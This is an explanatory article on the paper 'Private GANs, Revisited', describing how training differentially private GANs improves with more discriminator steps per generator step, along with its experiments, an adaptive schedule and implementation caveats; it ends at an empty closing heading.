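# "Private GANs, Revisited": how Bie, Kamath and Zhang improved the training of differentially private image generators

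## What the paper set out to fix

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learns to make images like those in a training set. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what an output can reveal about any one person's record. In *Private GANs, Revisited*, Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023) argued that the standard way of training a GAN under differential privacy works far better than its published results had suggested. The method adds noise to the training of only one of the two networks, which weakens it. Giving that network more training steps for each step of the other offsets much of this effect.

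Alex Bie, the first author, and Gautam Kamath were at the University of Waterloo, and Guojun Zhang was at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab. The title page lists Kamath and Zhang alphabetically and mentions that Bie interned at Huawei. They presented an early version as a poster at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on synthetic data, posted a preprint on 6 February 2023, and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that October. In the workshop abstract, they wrote that the method matched or beat the best results in private image synthesis. In the journal abstract, they compared it only with other ways of making a GAN private, but said that it beat them all.

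### Why synthetic data, and what privacy means here

Hospitals and banks hold records that outside researchers could use but are not allowed to see. One older remedy is to publish sanitized statistics for a task chosen in advance. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) pointed out in *GS-WGAN* that such releases generalize poorly to tasks the publisher did not foresee. A synthetic dataset has the same form as the original, so in principle any analysis that runs on the real records will also run on the synthetic ones.

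Artificial records are not automatically safe, though. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*, warned that a GAN can concentrate on its training examples, so that someone who draws enough samples has a considerable chance of recovering real ones. Differential privacy (DP) supplies a guarantee against this. Take a randomized algorithm M and two datasets X and X′ that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

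Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is the whole training procedure and its output is the finished model. Together, ε and δ make up the privacy budget. A smaller ε brings the two probabilities closer together, so the output depends less on whether any given person took part. δ is a small allowance for failure. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) advised keeping it below one divided by the number of records. The customary δ of 10⁻⁵ meets that condition for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images.

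Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's scan was in the training set. Leaving δ aside, at ε = 1 including the scan can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, so no output can raise the insurer's confidence above 73%. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000 and the insurer's confidence could reach 99.995%, which is almost no limit.

Practitioners use ε = 10 anyway. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, rates ε ≤ 1 as strong protection and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable for many applications, although it describes the second figure as a widely used but undocumented goal. Above 10, it advises against relying on the formal guarantee alone. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) applies the same ranges to synthetic data. Larger values are tolerated partly because ε bounds the worst case, and experiments show that models trained with a large ε can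 still memorize much less than models trained without noise. Most of the image results in this literature use ε = 10, the top of the reasonable range.

### Two networks and a noisy gradient

A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the design, compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with competition improving both until nobody can tell fake notes from genuine ones. Training usually adjusts the discriminator D to lower −log D(x) on real images x and −log(1 − D(x̃)) on fake images x̃, and adjusts the generator to lower −log D(x̃).

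The generator learns about the real images only through the discriminator's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the generator's parameters so that its images look more real. If the discriminator cannot distinguish real images from fake ones, this gradient contains little useful information.

Ordinary training computes a gradient on a small batch of examples, uses it to adjust the parameters slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Abadi and colleagues made this process private with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD). Their algorithm computes a separate gradient g for each example and clips it, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), so that its norm is at most C. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped gradients to hide any single example's contribution.

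Each noisy step adds to the privacy loss, and privacy accounting calculates the total. Abadi and colleagues showed that for suitable settings ε grows roughly as q√T/σ, where q is the fraction of the data in an average batch and T is the number of steps. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general theorem then available gave ε ≈ 9.34. Their own method, the moments accountant, tracks the distribution of the privacy loss more closely and gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training run.

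### The training algorithm, step by step

DPGAN is the name for a GAN whose discriminator learns by DPSGD and whose generator learns in the ordinary way. Algorithm 1 of *Private GANs, Revisited* sets out the procedure. The user chooses an expected batch size B, a clipping length C, a noise level σ, a total number T of discriminator steps, and n_D, the number of discriminator steps per generator step. The program then repeats this loop:

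1. Sample a real batch. Each of the N training images enters with probability q = B/N, independently of the rest, so the batch size varies around B. An image that stays out of the batch cannot leak anything in that step.
2. Sample a batch of B fake images from the current generator.
3. Compute the gradient of the discriminator's loss separately for each image, and clip each gradient to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
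5. Rescale the noisy sum to an average and use it to update the discriminator.
6. If the number of discriminator steps so far is a multiple of n_D, draw fresh fakes and update the generator once, with an ordinary gradient: no clipping, no noise. Otherwise go straight back to the top.

After T discriminator steps the loop stops. The accountant computes ε from T, σ, q and δ, and the program returns the generator.

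The update in the last step can be clean because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and F is any function that does not use the data again, then applying F to the output of M is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. In DPGAN, M is the sequence of noisy discriminator updates. The generator's parameters depend only on that sequence and on random numbers independent of the training images, so they have the same privacy guarantee. The guarantee also covers every image the generator makes, so the owner of the data can release a million samples for the same ε as ten.

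The accountant also doesn't take n_D, the number of discriminator steps per generator step, as an input, because only discriminator steps add to the privacy loss. With T, σ and q fixed, a user can raise n_D from 1 to 100 without changing ε. The only drawback is that the generator then receives a hundredth as many updates.

The proof assumes ideal random noise, which a computer only approximates. Bie and colleagues warn that their published code is research software, unsuitable for releasing real sensitive data, because it does not address secure random number generation or weaknesses in floating-point arithmetic.

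### How to score a fake image

Researchers judge private generators mainly by two numbers. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every image into a list of features. The evaluator fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set, with means μ and μ′ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ′, and computes

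FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½).

Lower is better. In the tables of Chen and colleagues, real MNIST images score about 1.

Downstream accuracy measures how useful the generated images are for training a classifier. The evaluator generates labelled images, trains a classifier on them alone, and measures how often it classifies real test images correctly. Chen and colleagues used 60,000 generated images, the same number as in the original training set. For someone who plans to train models on the released data, downstream accuracy matters more than how the images look.

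Both measures can expose mode collapse, in which the generator produces near-copies of a few images. A generator that draws the same flawless 7 over and over may fool the discriminator for a while, but the covariance of its features shrinks, which raises FID, and a classifier that has seen only that 7 will make mistakes on other people's handwriting.

### Why researchers had moved on from DPGAN

Xie and colleagues introduced DPGAN in 2018 in a slightly different form. They added noise to the discriminator's gradients but clipped its weights instead of the gradients, to between −0.01 and 0.01 on MNIST, and proved that this bounds the gradients too. They took five discriminator steps per generator step on MNIST, and two on the hospital records of 46,520 intensive-care patients. As ε fell, the digits blurred and classifiers trained on them got worse, though Xie and colleagues reported no mode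 collapse. Their ε values can't be compared with totals from a modern privacy accountant. As written, the lemma that sets their noise level covers only the data used between two generator updates, and the proof for the finished generator adds no further privacy loss for the 500,000 generator updates of the MNIST run.

In later comparisons, the method performed poorly. At ε = 10, Chen and colleagues measured an FID of 179 for a GAN trained with DPSGD on MNIST and 244 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Convolutional classifiers trained on its output reached 63% and 46% accuracy, compared with 99% and 91% for classifiers trained on real images. Long, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *G-PATE*, also described a significant loss of utility, worst at small privacy budgets. This evidence was limited, however, because Chen and colleagues tested only one implementation, the only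 one that came with both working code and a privacy analysis. Their results therefore reflected one set of training choices as much as the method.

They blamed gradient clipping. The clipping length was typically around 4, while the gradients they observed had lengths of about 12, give or take 10, so clipping discarded much of the signal. A good clipping length C was also hard to find, and it changed with the learning rate and the architecture.

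Several groups therefore looked for another place to add the noise. Some borrowed from PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a scheme that splits the private data into disjoint parts, trains a "teacher" model on each, and releases only noisy tallies of the teachers' votes. Since each record reaches only one teacher, it can change only one vote. In *PATE-GAN* (2019), the teachers are discriminators that label generated records as real or fake. A student discriminator learns from the noisy labels and trains the generator. Long and colleagues objected that the student sees only generated records, so it has nothing to learn from if the early ones are all obvious fakes. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev and colleagues (2025) found that none of six open-source implementations reproduced the original utility results and that all six leaked more privacy than intended.

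The other schemes don't make the discriminator private, because nobody releases it. DPGAN does, which arguably wastes privacy budget. GS-WGAN trains its discriminators on real data without noise and adds noise to the gradient that a discriminator passes back to the generator's images. Chen and colleagues chose a loss function that keeps this gradient's length near 1, so that clipping at C = 1 removes little, and the FID on MNIST fell to 61. G-PATE protects the same gradient by voting. Each teacher discriminator computes how a fake image should change, the algorithm compresses these gradients and sorts their values into bins, and the generator receives the bins that win a noisy vote. *DataLens* (Wang, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) keeps the teachers but has each one send only the signs of its largest gradient entries, which reduces the noise that privacy requires.

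DPGAN adds noise when training the discriminator, so each discriminator step uses some of the privacy budget and generator steps use none. Adding the noise instead to what the discriminator passes to the generator reverses this. The discriminator can then be as strong as its data allow, which looked like a decisive advantage as long as a discriminator trained with noise seemed bound to be poor. Bie, Kamath and Zhang kept the noise where DPGAN puts it and changed other parts of the training.

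## Choosing the number of discriminator steps, the batch size and the noise

Bie and colleagues started from DCGAN, a convolutional image GAN by Radford, Metz and Chintala, and changed little to make it private. They gave the generator and the discriminator the class label as an extra input, so that a user can choose which digit to generate and train a classifier on the generated images. They also removed batch normalization, a standard component that rescales each image's features using the average and spread of the whole batch.

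Batch normalization conflicts with DPSGD. Clipping limits one person's influence only if each gradient depends on a single training image, and batch normalization makes every gradient depend on all the images in the batch. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for using layer normalization in its private models of genetic data. Layer normalization rescales each example using only that example's features.

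For the baseline, Bie and colleagues set the expected batch size B to 128, the noise level σ to 1 and the clipping length C to 1. On MNIST, an average batch holds about 0.2% of the training images, and a budget of ε = 10 allows 450,000 discriminator steps, equivalent to 960 passes through the training set.

A clipping length C of 1 is far below the gradient lengths of about 12 that Chen and colleagues saw in their private GAN. If C is shorter than nearly every gradient, halving it halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, and doubling the learning rate restores both. The exact value of C hardly matters in that range, so it needs little tuning.

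### Dividing 450,000 steps

Privacy fixes the number of discriminator steps at 450,000 but leaves the number of generator steps open. Dividing 450,000 by n_D, the number of discriminator steps per generator step, gives the number of updates the generator receives. Bie and colleagues trained the same GAN at several values of n_D, each time at ε = 10:

| n_D | Generator steps | FID on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
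| 1 | 450,000 | 205.3 |
| 10 | 45,000 | 103.4 |
| 50 | 9,000 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 4,500 | 21.0 |
| 200 | 2,250 | 26.6 |

Raising n_D from 1 to 50 cut the FID by a factor of eleven, although the generator received only a fiftieth as many updates. The accuracy of classifiers trained on the images rose from 40.3% to 93.0%. Without privacy, the same code reaches an FID of 3.4 and an accuracy of 97.1%, so changing n_D alone closed most of the gap between private and non-private training.

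The FID rises much more when n_D is too low than when it is too high. Lowering n_D from 50 to 10 adds 85 points, while raising it to 200 adds only 8, so a high guess is safer if n_D has to be guessed. Xie and colleagues used five steps for MNIST, which is in the range where this sweep gave poor images, though their GAN also differed in other ways.

The best value also depends on the data. On FashionMNIST, the clothing dataset, Bie and colleagues got their best result at n_D = 100.

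### Early peaks and unfinished generators

When n_D is too low, image quality improves for a while and then collapses. At n_D = 10, quality peaked after about 50,000 discriminator steps, when ε had reached about 2.85. By then the generator had received 5,000 updates, slightly more than it receives in the whole run at n_D = 100. The remaining 400,000 discriminator steps used up the rest of the privacy budget and made the images worse. Bie and colleagues attribute the decline to the discriminator no longer being accurate enough to guide the generator.

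When n_D is too high, the generator receives good guidance but too few updates, and the privacy budget runs out while its images are still improving. A user can therefore adjust n_D by tracking image quality over training, raising it if quality starts to worsen early and lowering it if quality is still improving at the end.

Earlier researchers had also noticed the early peaks. Neunhoeffer, Wu and Dwork (2020), in *Private Post-GAN Boosting*, observed that the last generator of a private run may match the data poorly even when a mixture of generators from different points in the run matches it well. They credited the observation to Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing*.

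That earlier study trained a private GAN on the records of 6,000 participants in a blood-pressure trial, then generated synthetic patients using models from several stages of training. Selecting those models required using the real records again, which added to the privacy loss. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues allotted ε = 3.5 to training and 0.05 to each selected model, up to 0.5 for all selections, for a total of 4.

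Neunhoeffer and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure that runs after training. It works on the generators and discriminators saved along the way:

1. Draw samples from every saved generator and give them all equal weight.
2. Pick a saved discriminator at random, favouring those that best separate the weighted samples from the real data. This step uses the real data, so it costs privacy.
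3. Raise the weight of each sample in proportion to exp(η·D(x)), where D(x) is the chosen discriminator's estimate that sample x is real and η sets the size of the change.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, then average the weights over all rounds and draw the final dataset accordingly.

The procedure requires no change to the GAN, but training has to stop earlier to leave some of the privacy budget unused. Neunhoeffer and colleagues used 80 to 90% of ε for training and the rest for reweighting.

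On MNIST at ε = 10, reweighting raised a version of the inception score from 8.07 to 8.58. This score measures how recognizable and varied the images are, using a digit classifier, and real test images get 9.93. The final generator of a GAN trained without privacy scored 8.41, so reweighting more than offset the effect of the noise on this measure.

Reweighting helped much less when all the saved generators were bad. In a test with 25 small clusters of points at ε = 1, only 3.1% of the last generator's samples were of high quality, and reweighting raised the share to 4.4%. For the last generator of a non-private GAN, the share was 90%. Reweighting can only select among samples the generators have already produced, whereas a higher n_D changes what the generators learn. The two could be combined, since Neunhoeffer and colleagues designed reweighting for any GAN that saves its intermediate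 networks.

### Larger batches and more noise

Another way to help the discriminator is to make each of its steps less noisy. In the baseline, the clipped gradients of 128 real images add up to a vector of length at most 128, and usually much shorter because they point in different directions. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, so for a discriminator with a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about the square root of a million, or 1,000. In each step, the noise is therefore about eight times as long as the longest possible sum of the gradients.

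With a batch of 2,048, the real images can contribute up to 2,048. Each image enters the batches more often, so the user has to raise σ to limit the privacy loss. With σ = 4, the noise vector has a length of about 4,000, roughly twice the maximum contribution from the real images. Relative to that maximum, the noise in each step is about a quarter of what it is in the baseline, but the privacy budget allows fewer steps.

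Bie and colleagues searched over this trade-off by trying batch sizes of 64, 128, 512 and 2,048. At 128 they tested noise levels of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. For other batch sizes they multiplied these levels by the square root of the ratio of the batch size to 128, which gives 2.4, 4.0 and 5.6 at 2,048. For ε = 1 they multiplied every noise level by five. For each combination of batch size and noise level they varied n_D, skipping values that seemed sure to fail.

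For every combination of batch size and noise, the FID fell and then rose as n_D increased. Larger batches reached their lowest FID at smaller values of n_D. With B = 2,048 and σ = 4, the best n_D was 5. The best large-batch run at ε = 10 used σ = 5.6 and n_D = 20. Both n_D values are well below the 50 that worked well for the baseline.

For this reason, a number of discriminator steps that works in one project may not suit another. *How to DP-fy Your Data* summarizes the finding as taking many discriminator steps per generator step, sometimes more than 50, but 50 would be too many with batches of 2,048.

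The total number of generator updates varies less than n_D does. A standard approximation for privacy accounting gives roughly 53,000 discriminator steps at B = 2,048 and σ = 4, and 106,000 at σ = 5.6. Dividing by the best n_D gives about 10,600 generator updates in one case and 5,300 in the other. The baseline used 9,000 at its best setting and 4,500 at its next best. A few thousand generator updates seems a reasonable first guess for a small GAN on digits, although this is based on only a handful of runs on one dataset.

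Larger batches also need more computation. By the same approximation, the best large-batch run processes about 217 million real images, counting repeats, compared with 58 million in the baseline.

Larger batches took more computation but did not always improve results. At ε = 1, a strong privacy setting, the accuracy of classifiers trained on the generated MNIST digits fell from 76.9% to 67.5% when Bie and colleagues moved to larger batches. This is a reason to check downstream accuracy as well as FID before choosing a configuration, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* cautions that FID may not track performance on a particular task.

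### Network size and learning rate

Adjusting the discriminator's size or learning rate could also help balance a private GAN, and neither change weakens the privacy guarantee in itself. Cutting the number of parameters to a quarter halves the norm of the noise vector, but a smaller network may miss some differences between real and fake images. A higher learning rate makes the discriminator's parameters change more at each step, but it magnifies the noise by the same factor as the signal.

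Bie and colleagues ran ablations on both, meaning experiments that vary one part of the method to see how much the results depend on it. Their main sweep held the architecture and the learning rate fixed, so changes to these did not contribute to the fall in FID from 205.3 to 18.5.

In *PrAda-GAN*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2025) later studied the learning rate in more detail, using tables of numbers. They trained a private GAN on artificial datasets with ten variables and 2,000 records. They varied the discriminator's learning rate while holding the generator's fixed, then did the reverse, repeating each setting 20 times at noise levels of 1, 3, 5 and 7. In every case, raising the learning rate first reduced the error and then increased it.

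Jia and colleagues tuned the learning rate but still used extra discriminator steps, for the same reason as Bie and colleagues. They took ten per generator step on all three of their real datasets. This shows that the idea carries over from images to tables, though not whether ten was the best choice there.

### Running the code

The MNIST run at n_D = 50, one of the configurations in Bie and colleagues' public code, takes about eight hours and uses about 15 GB of memory on one V100, a data-centre graphics card that was already several years old in 2023. The non-private version needs 6 GB. DPSGD uses more largely because it must store a separate gradient for each image before clipping.

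Training ran 450,000 discriminator steps in eight hours, or about 16 per second. Raising n_D does not lengthen training, since the number of discriminator steps stays the same and the number of generator steps falls. Training at n_D = 1 would take another 441,000 generator updates, and the images would be much worse. Searching for the right n_D does take time, because every candidate needs its own run. If the search compares results with the real data, it also uses some of the privacy budget.

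Users can set the batch size, the noise level, the total number of discriminator steps and n_D in a configuration file, and can switch privacy off for comparison. Another option splits a large batch into pieces that fit in memory, which makes the 2,048-image runs possible on ordinary hardware. Users can also turn on an adaptive schedule that changes n_D during training.

The repository's n_D = 50 configuration gives an FID of 19.4, close to the published 18.5, and matches the published accuracy of 93.0%. Anyone repeating the run should install the listed software versions. Bie and colleagues built the program on version 1.1.3 of Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, and report that their tests fail on version 1.4.0.

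There are practical reasons for their warning against using the code on real sensitive data. The fast random number generators common in machine learning are not designed to resist prediction, and an attacker who reconstructed the noise could subtract it. Floating-point arithmetic also rounds the noise, which can reveal information about the value it was added to.

Testing the finished program may not reveal an insecure random number generator. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeltaSiege, a tool that searches differential privacy programs for violations of their privacy guarantee, found about as many violations with a secure generator as with an insecure one. An organization adapting the code for patient records would have to replace the generator and address the rounding problem before relying on the ε that the program reports.

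## Why extra discriminator steps help, and a schedule that adjusts them

Raising n_D from 1 to 50 cut the FID on MNIST from 205.3 to 18.5 without using any more of the privacy budget. Bie and colleagues explain the improvement with three premises:

1. The generator improves only while the discriminator can tell real images from fake ones.
2. DPGAN adds noise to the discriminator's updates and none to the generator's. This one-sided noise destroys the discriminator's ability to tell the images apart.
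3. More discriminator steps on a fixed generator restore that ability.

Xie and colleagues had already written in 2018 that noise disturbs the discriminator's training and so harms the generator indirectly, but they did not tune the number of discriminator steps. Their DPGAN was a private version of the GAN in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), with the same loss function. For MNIST, they kept the default of five discriminator steps per generator step, along with the batch size, learning rate and weight clipping, although the original GAN was trained without privacy noise.

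### How accurate the discriminator is

Bie and colleagues measured the discriminator's accuracy on a mix of real and fake images just before each generator update. Without privacy, accuracy settled at around 60%. With privacy and n_D = 1, it dropped at the start of training to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and never recovered.

An accuracy of 50% can also be a sign of success. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved that for a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

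D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data and p_g are the probability densities of real and generated images. If the generator matches the data perfectly, D* equals ½ everywhere and no discriminator can do better than guessing. The FID shows which case applies. At n_D = 1 it was 205.3, so the images were plainly fake and a competent discriminator would have spotted most of them.

With more steps per generator update, the discriminator's accuracy started higher and declined as the generator improved. At n_D = 10, it fell below 50% after about 5,000 generator updates, or 50,000 discriminator steps, when image quality also peaked. At n_D = 50, it fell below 50% after about the same number of generator updates, or about 250,000 discriminator steps. The images improved little afterwards.

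An accuracy below 50% means the discriminator does worse than random guessing. This can happen when the generator has adapted to the discriminator's current weaknesses and the next few noisy steps do not correct them.

The timing fits the premise that the generator needs a competent discriminator, but does not prove it. Improvement in the generator is enough to lower the discriminator's accuracy, and the images might stop improving for an unrelated reason. The runs also differ in how many updates the generator has received at any given ε.

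### Restarting from the same point

To separate these effects, Bie and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment:

1. They trained a GAN without privacy for 3,000 generator steps.
2. They saved both networks, along with the state of their optimizers, after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 generator steps.
3. They restarted training from each saved point several times, with and without privacy and with different values of n_D.
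4. They continued each run for 1,000 generator steps and tracked the discriminator's accuracy, the FID and the downstream accuracy.

All runs from one saved point start with the same generator and discriminator, so differences in discriminator accuracy cannot come from differences in the generator's initial quality. The generator also receives 1,000 updates in every run, so a high n_D cannot be helping only because the generator is updated less often.

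The results agreed with the explanation. Discriminator accuracy rose with n_D and was lower against later generators, which were better. The generator improved when the discriminator was accurate enough.

The runs in this experiment use different amounts of the privacy budget, because 1,000 generator steps take 1,000 discriminator steps at n_D = 1 and 50,000 at n_D = 50. The experiment therefore supports the proposed mechanism, but the evidence that extra steps are a good use of the budget comes from the full runs at ε = 10.

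A rough calculation suggests why extra discriminator steps help. Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator takes n steps, and the true gradient changes little between them. The useful parts of the n updates point in nearly the same direction, so their sum grows in proportion to n. The noise is independent at each step, so its sum grows only as √n. The signal-to-noise ratio after 50 steps is therefore about seven times the ratio after one. In practice the gain is smaller, because the true gradient shrinks as the discriminator improves.

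### Less noise or a higher learning rate

If noise weakens the discriminator, adding less of it should also help. Bie and colleagues kept n_D at 1 and the budget at ε = 10, and tried noise levels σ from 0.8 down to 0.4. The best FID was 127.1 and the best downstream accuracy was 57.5%. Both are better than the baseline at σ = 1, but much worse than the results at n_D = 50.

With less noise, each step uses more of the privacy budget. At σ = 0.4, the budget runs out after only 360 discriminator steps, compared with 450,000 at σ = 1. With n_D = 1, the generator also gets only 360 updates. The poor results could therefore mean that the generator had too few updates to learn from a competent discriminator. Still, the test shows that, on this dataset, many noisy steps work better than a few cleaner ones at ε = 10.

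Bie and colleagues also raised the discriminator's learning rate by factors of up to 50, again at n_D = 1, and the best downstream accuracy was 54.5%. A single step at 50 times the learning rate can move the discriminator as far as 50 ordinary steps, but its noise does not average out. The result suggests that the discriminator needs repeated, independent gradient estimates between generator updates, not merely faster learning.

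### The same change without privacy

To test whether extra discriminator steps help GANs in general, Bie and colleagues also tried n_D = 10 without privacy. The FID worsened from 3.4 to 8.3, whereas the same change had halved it in private training, which suggests that the benefit depends on the privacy noise.

In theory, a stronger discriminator can be a disadvantage. *Wasserstein GAN* shows that when an ordinary discriminator becomes nearly perfect, the gradient it passes to the generator can vanish. If D gives every fake almost zero probability of being real, a small change to a fake barely changes its score. Goodfellow and colleagues had reduced this problem early in training by having the generator maximize log D on its fakes, as DPGAN also does, but a perfect discriminator may still not provide useful gradients.

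The premise about the generator therefore holds only within limits. The discriminator has to be better than chance, but more accuracy is not always better. A private discriminator at n_D = 1 is far from too accurate, since its accuracy would have to rise by ten percentage points to match the non-private one.

### A slower generator

All these tests use MNIST, whose small grey digits are among the easiest images to generate. The best n_D on FashionMNIST was also high, which fits the explanation, but Bie and colleagues did not repeat the accuracy measurements and restarts on harder images. With colour photographs, a discriminator may become too weak to help at a quite different point.

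They also left out one obvious alternative, which is to keep n_D at 1 and cut the generator's learning rate to a fiftieth. Over 50 discriminator steps, the generator would then move roughly as far as it does in one normal update, and much of the discriminator's noise would still average out. Earlier work suggests this approach. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that alternating between the two networks keeps the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly enough. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) likewise states that with only a few discriminator steps, the method is well founded only if each change to the generator is small.

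The appendices of *Private GANs, Revisited* include several learning-rate tests, but none lowers the generator's rate alone. The experiments show that a private discriminator needs more training for each unit of change in the generator, but without such a test they don't show that raising n_D is the only or best way to provide it. Lowering the generator's rate wouldn't need extra privacy budget either, though it would take more computation than raising n_D because every discriminator step would come with a generator step.

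There is also no proof that extra steps restore the balance. Jia and colleagues, who adopted the explanation for private tables, divide the training error into a part caused by privacy noise and a part that would remain without the noise. They attribute the first part to a weaker discriminator and list longer discriminator training as one remedy, alongside better versions of DPSGD and the use of additional non-private information. But their guarantees for the finished generator assume that the total error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

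### Earlier advice on discriminator steps

The original GAN algorithm of Goodfellow and colleagues already allowed the discriminator to be trained more often than the generator, with a setting k for the number of discriminator steps per generator step. They used k = 1 because it required the least computation, but warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator can cause mode collapse, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

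*Wasserstein GAN* goes further and recommends training the critic, its version of the discriminator, until it is optimal. The critic's score estimates a distance between the real and generated distributions, which is reliable only if the critic is well trained. The critic's gradient does not vanish as it improves, so the only drawback of extra steps is the added computing time. The paper's default was five critic steps for each generator step.

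The closest precedent is *How to Train a GAN?*, a list of practical tips by Chintala, Denton and colleagues (2016). Tip 14 is to train the discriminator more in some cases, "especially when you have noise". The tip is labelled "notsure" and comes with no experiment or explanation.

In an appendix, Bie and colleagues reply that they did not know of this tip when they made their discovery and regard it as support for their finding. They interpret the noise in the tip as the noise people add to non-private GANs to stabilize training. They also suggest that other non-private work based on the same principle could improve private GANs.

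The objection is fair about the general idea. Bie and colleagues added a measurement of how much it matters under differential privacy, where the best number of discriminator steps was ten or twenty times the usual five used in their baseline. They also gave a testable explanation. The non-private evidence alone gave little reason to try 50 steps, since even ten made their own non-private GAN worse.

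### A schedule based on accuracy

Any fixed n_D is a compromise. Early on, the fakes are crude and a modest discriminator is good enough, so taking 50 steps per generator update wastes privacy budget. Later, the fakes are harder to recognize and the discriminator needs more steps. Bie and colleagues therefore proposed an adaptive schedule that starts at n_D = 1 and moves to the next value (2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on) whenever the discriminator becomes too inaccurate.

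Before each generator update, the program measures a_t, the share of a batch of fake images that the discriminator correctly labels as fake. It keeps a moving average of these measurements,

m_t = β·m_{t−1} + (1 − β)·a_t, with β = 0.99.

The program moves to the next value of n_D when m_t falls to a floor d, which Bie and colleagues set at 0.6 or 0.7, but only after a grace period of 2/(1 − β) = 200 generator steps at the current value. By then, measurements taken at the current value make up about 87% of the moving average, so m_t mostly reflects that value. Without the grace period, a few bad measurements could move the schedule through several values in quick succession.

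Suppose the floor is 0.6 and the program moved to n_D = 10 at generator step 1,000. At step 1,050 the moving average is 0.70, but from then on the discriminator recognizes only 55% of the fakes. After k more generator steps the average is 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.99^k. It drops below 0.60 after 110 steps, at step 1,160, but the grace period keeps n_D at 10 until step 1,200. By then the average is 0.583, still below the floor, so the program moves to n_D = 20. The next 200 generator steps will take 4,000 discriminator steps instead of 2,000.

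Starting with a low n_D uses few discriminator steps. Even if the discriminator is below the floor from the start, the schedule reaches n_D = 50 after 1,000 generator steps, with 200 at each of the five lower values. Those 1,000 generator steps take 200 × (1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 20) = 7,600 discriminator steps. At a fixed n_D of 50, they would take 50,000, which is a ninth of the baseline's whole budget.

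Non-private schedules have done the opposite, taking more critic steps at the start of training. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) follows the original Wasserstein code and takes 100 critic steps for each of the first 25 generator steps, 100 again after every 500 generator steps, and five otherwise. This gives the critic a good start, which makes sense when critic steps use no privacy budget.

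In their eleventh tip, Chintala and colleagues advise against using statistics such as losses to balance the two networks without a principled reason, because many people had tried it and found it hard. The measured link between discriminator accuracy and image quality gives the private schedule a better basis than most, though the accuracy floor still comes from trial and error.

### Measuring accuracy on fakes only

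The schedule sets n_D using the discriminator's accuracy on fake images only, because measuring that accuracy is post-processing and adds nothing to ε. Accuracy on real images would reveal something about those images, so the program would have to add noise to it and use part of the privacy budget that would otherwise go to training. The user would then have to decide how to split the budget.

Accuracy on fakes tracked overall accuracy well enough in the experiments, but the two can diverge. A discriminator that labels every image as fake scores 100% on fakes and 50% on an even mix of real and fake images. It would give the generator no useful guidance, yet the schedule would not change n_D. A discriminator that recognizes 70% of fakes and only 30% of real images also does no better than guessing on an even mix, but its accuracy on fakes would be above a floor of 0.6.

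The schedule can also raise n_D unnecessarily. When the generator becomes very good, the discriminator's accuracy falls because the generated images are hard to tell from real ones, but the schedule still raises n_D. The generator then gets fewer updates before the privacy budget runs out. A user can check for this by looking at the generated images, which uses none of the privacy budget.

### What the schedule gained

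At ε = 10, the adaptive schedule reached an FID of 12.8 on MNIST, compared with 13.2 for the best result with a fixed n_D and large batches. The difference is small, and the schedule may not have caused it, because the adaptive run also used batches of 512 images instead of 2,048.

The gain was much larger at ε = 1, where the FID fell from 106.2 to 52.6. Both runs at ε = 1 used the same batch size and noise level, so this is the better test of the schedule. The gain was probably larger because a small privacy budget allows far fewer useful discriminator steps, so wasting some early does more harm. Even so, 52.6 is a poor score next to 12.8, and the images at ε = 1 are still much worse.

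Bie, Kamath and Zhang's public code includes the schedule as the "ds" option. In their reruns at ε = 10, the adaptive configuration reached an FID of 13.3 and a downstream accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 19.4 and 93.0% for a fixed n_D of 50. Part of that gap probably comes from batch size, since the published adaptive run used 512 images per batch and the fixed baseline used 128. The adaptive configuration also needs about 25 GB of graphics memory instead of 15 GB.

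The schedule reduces the number of training runs needed to search for n_D, which may matter more on a new dataset than a few points of FID. Bie and colleagues tried only two floors, 0.6 and 0.7, and found that 0.7 worked better for large batches.

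## How good the results are, then and now

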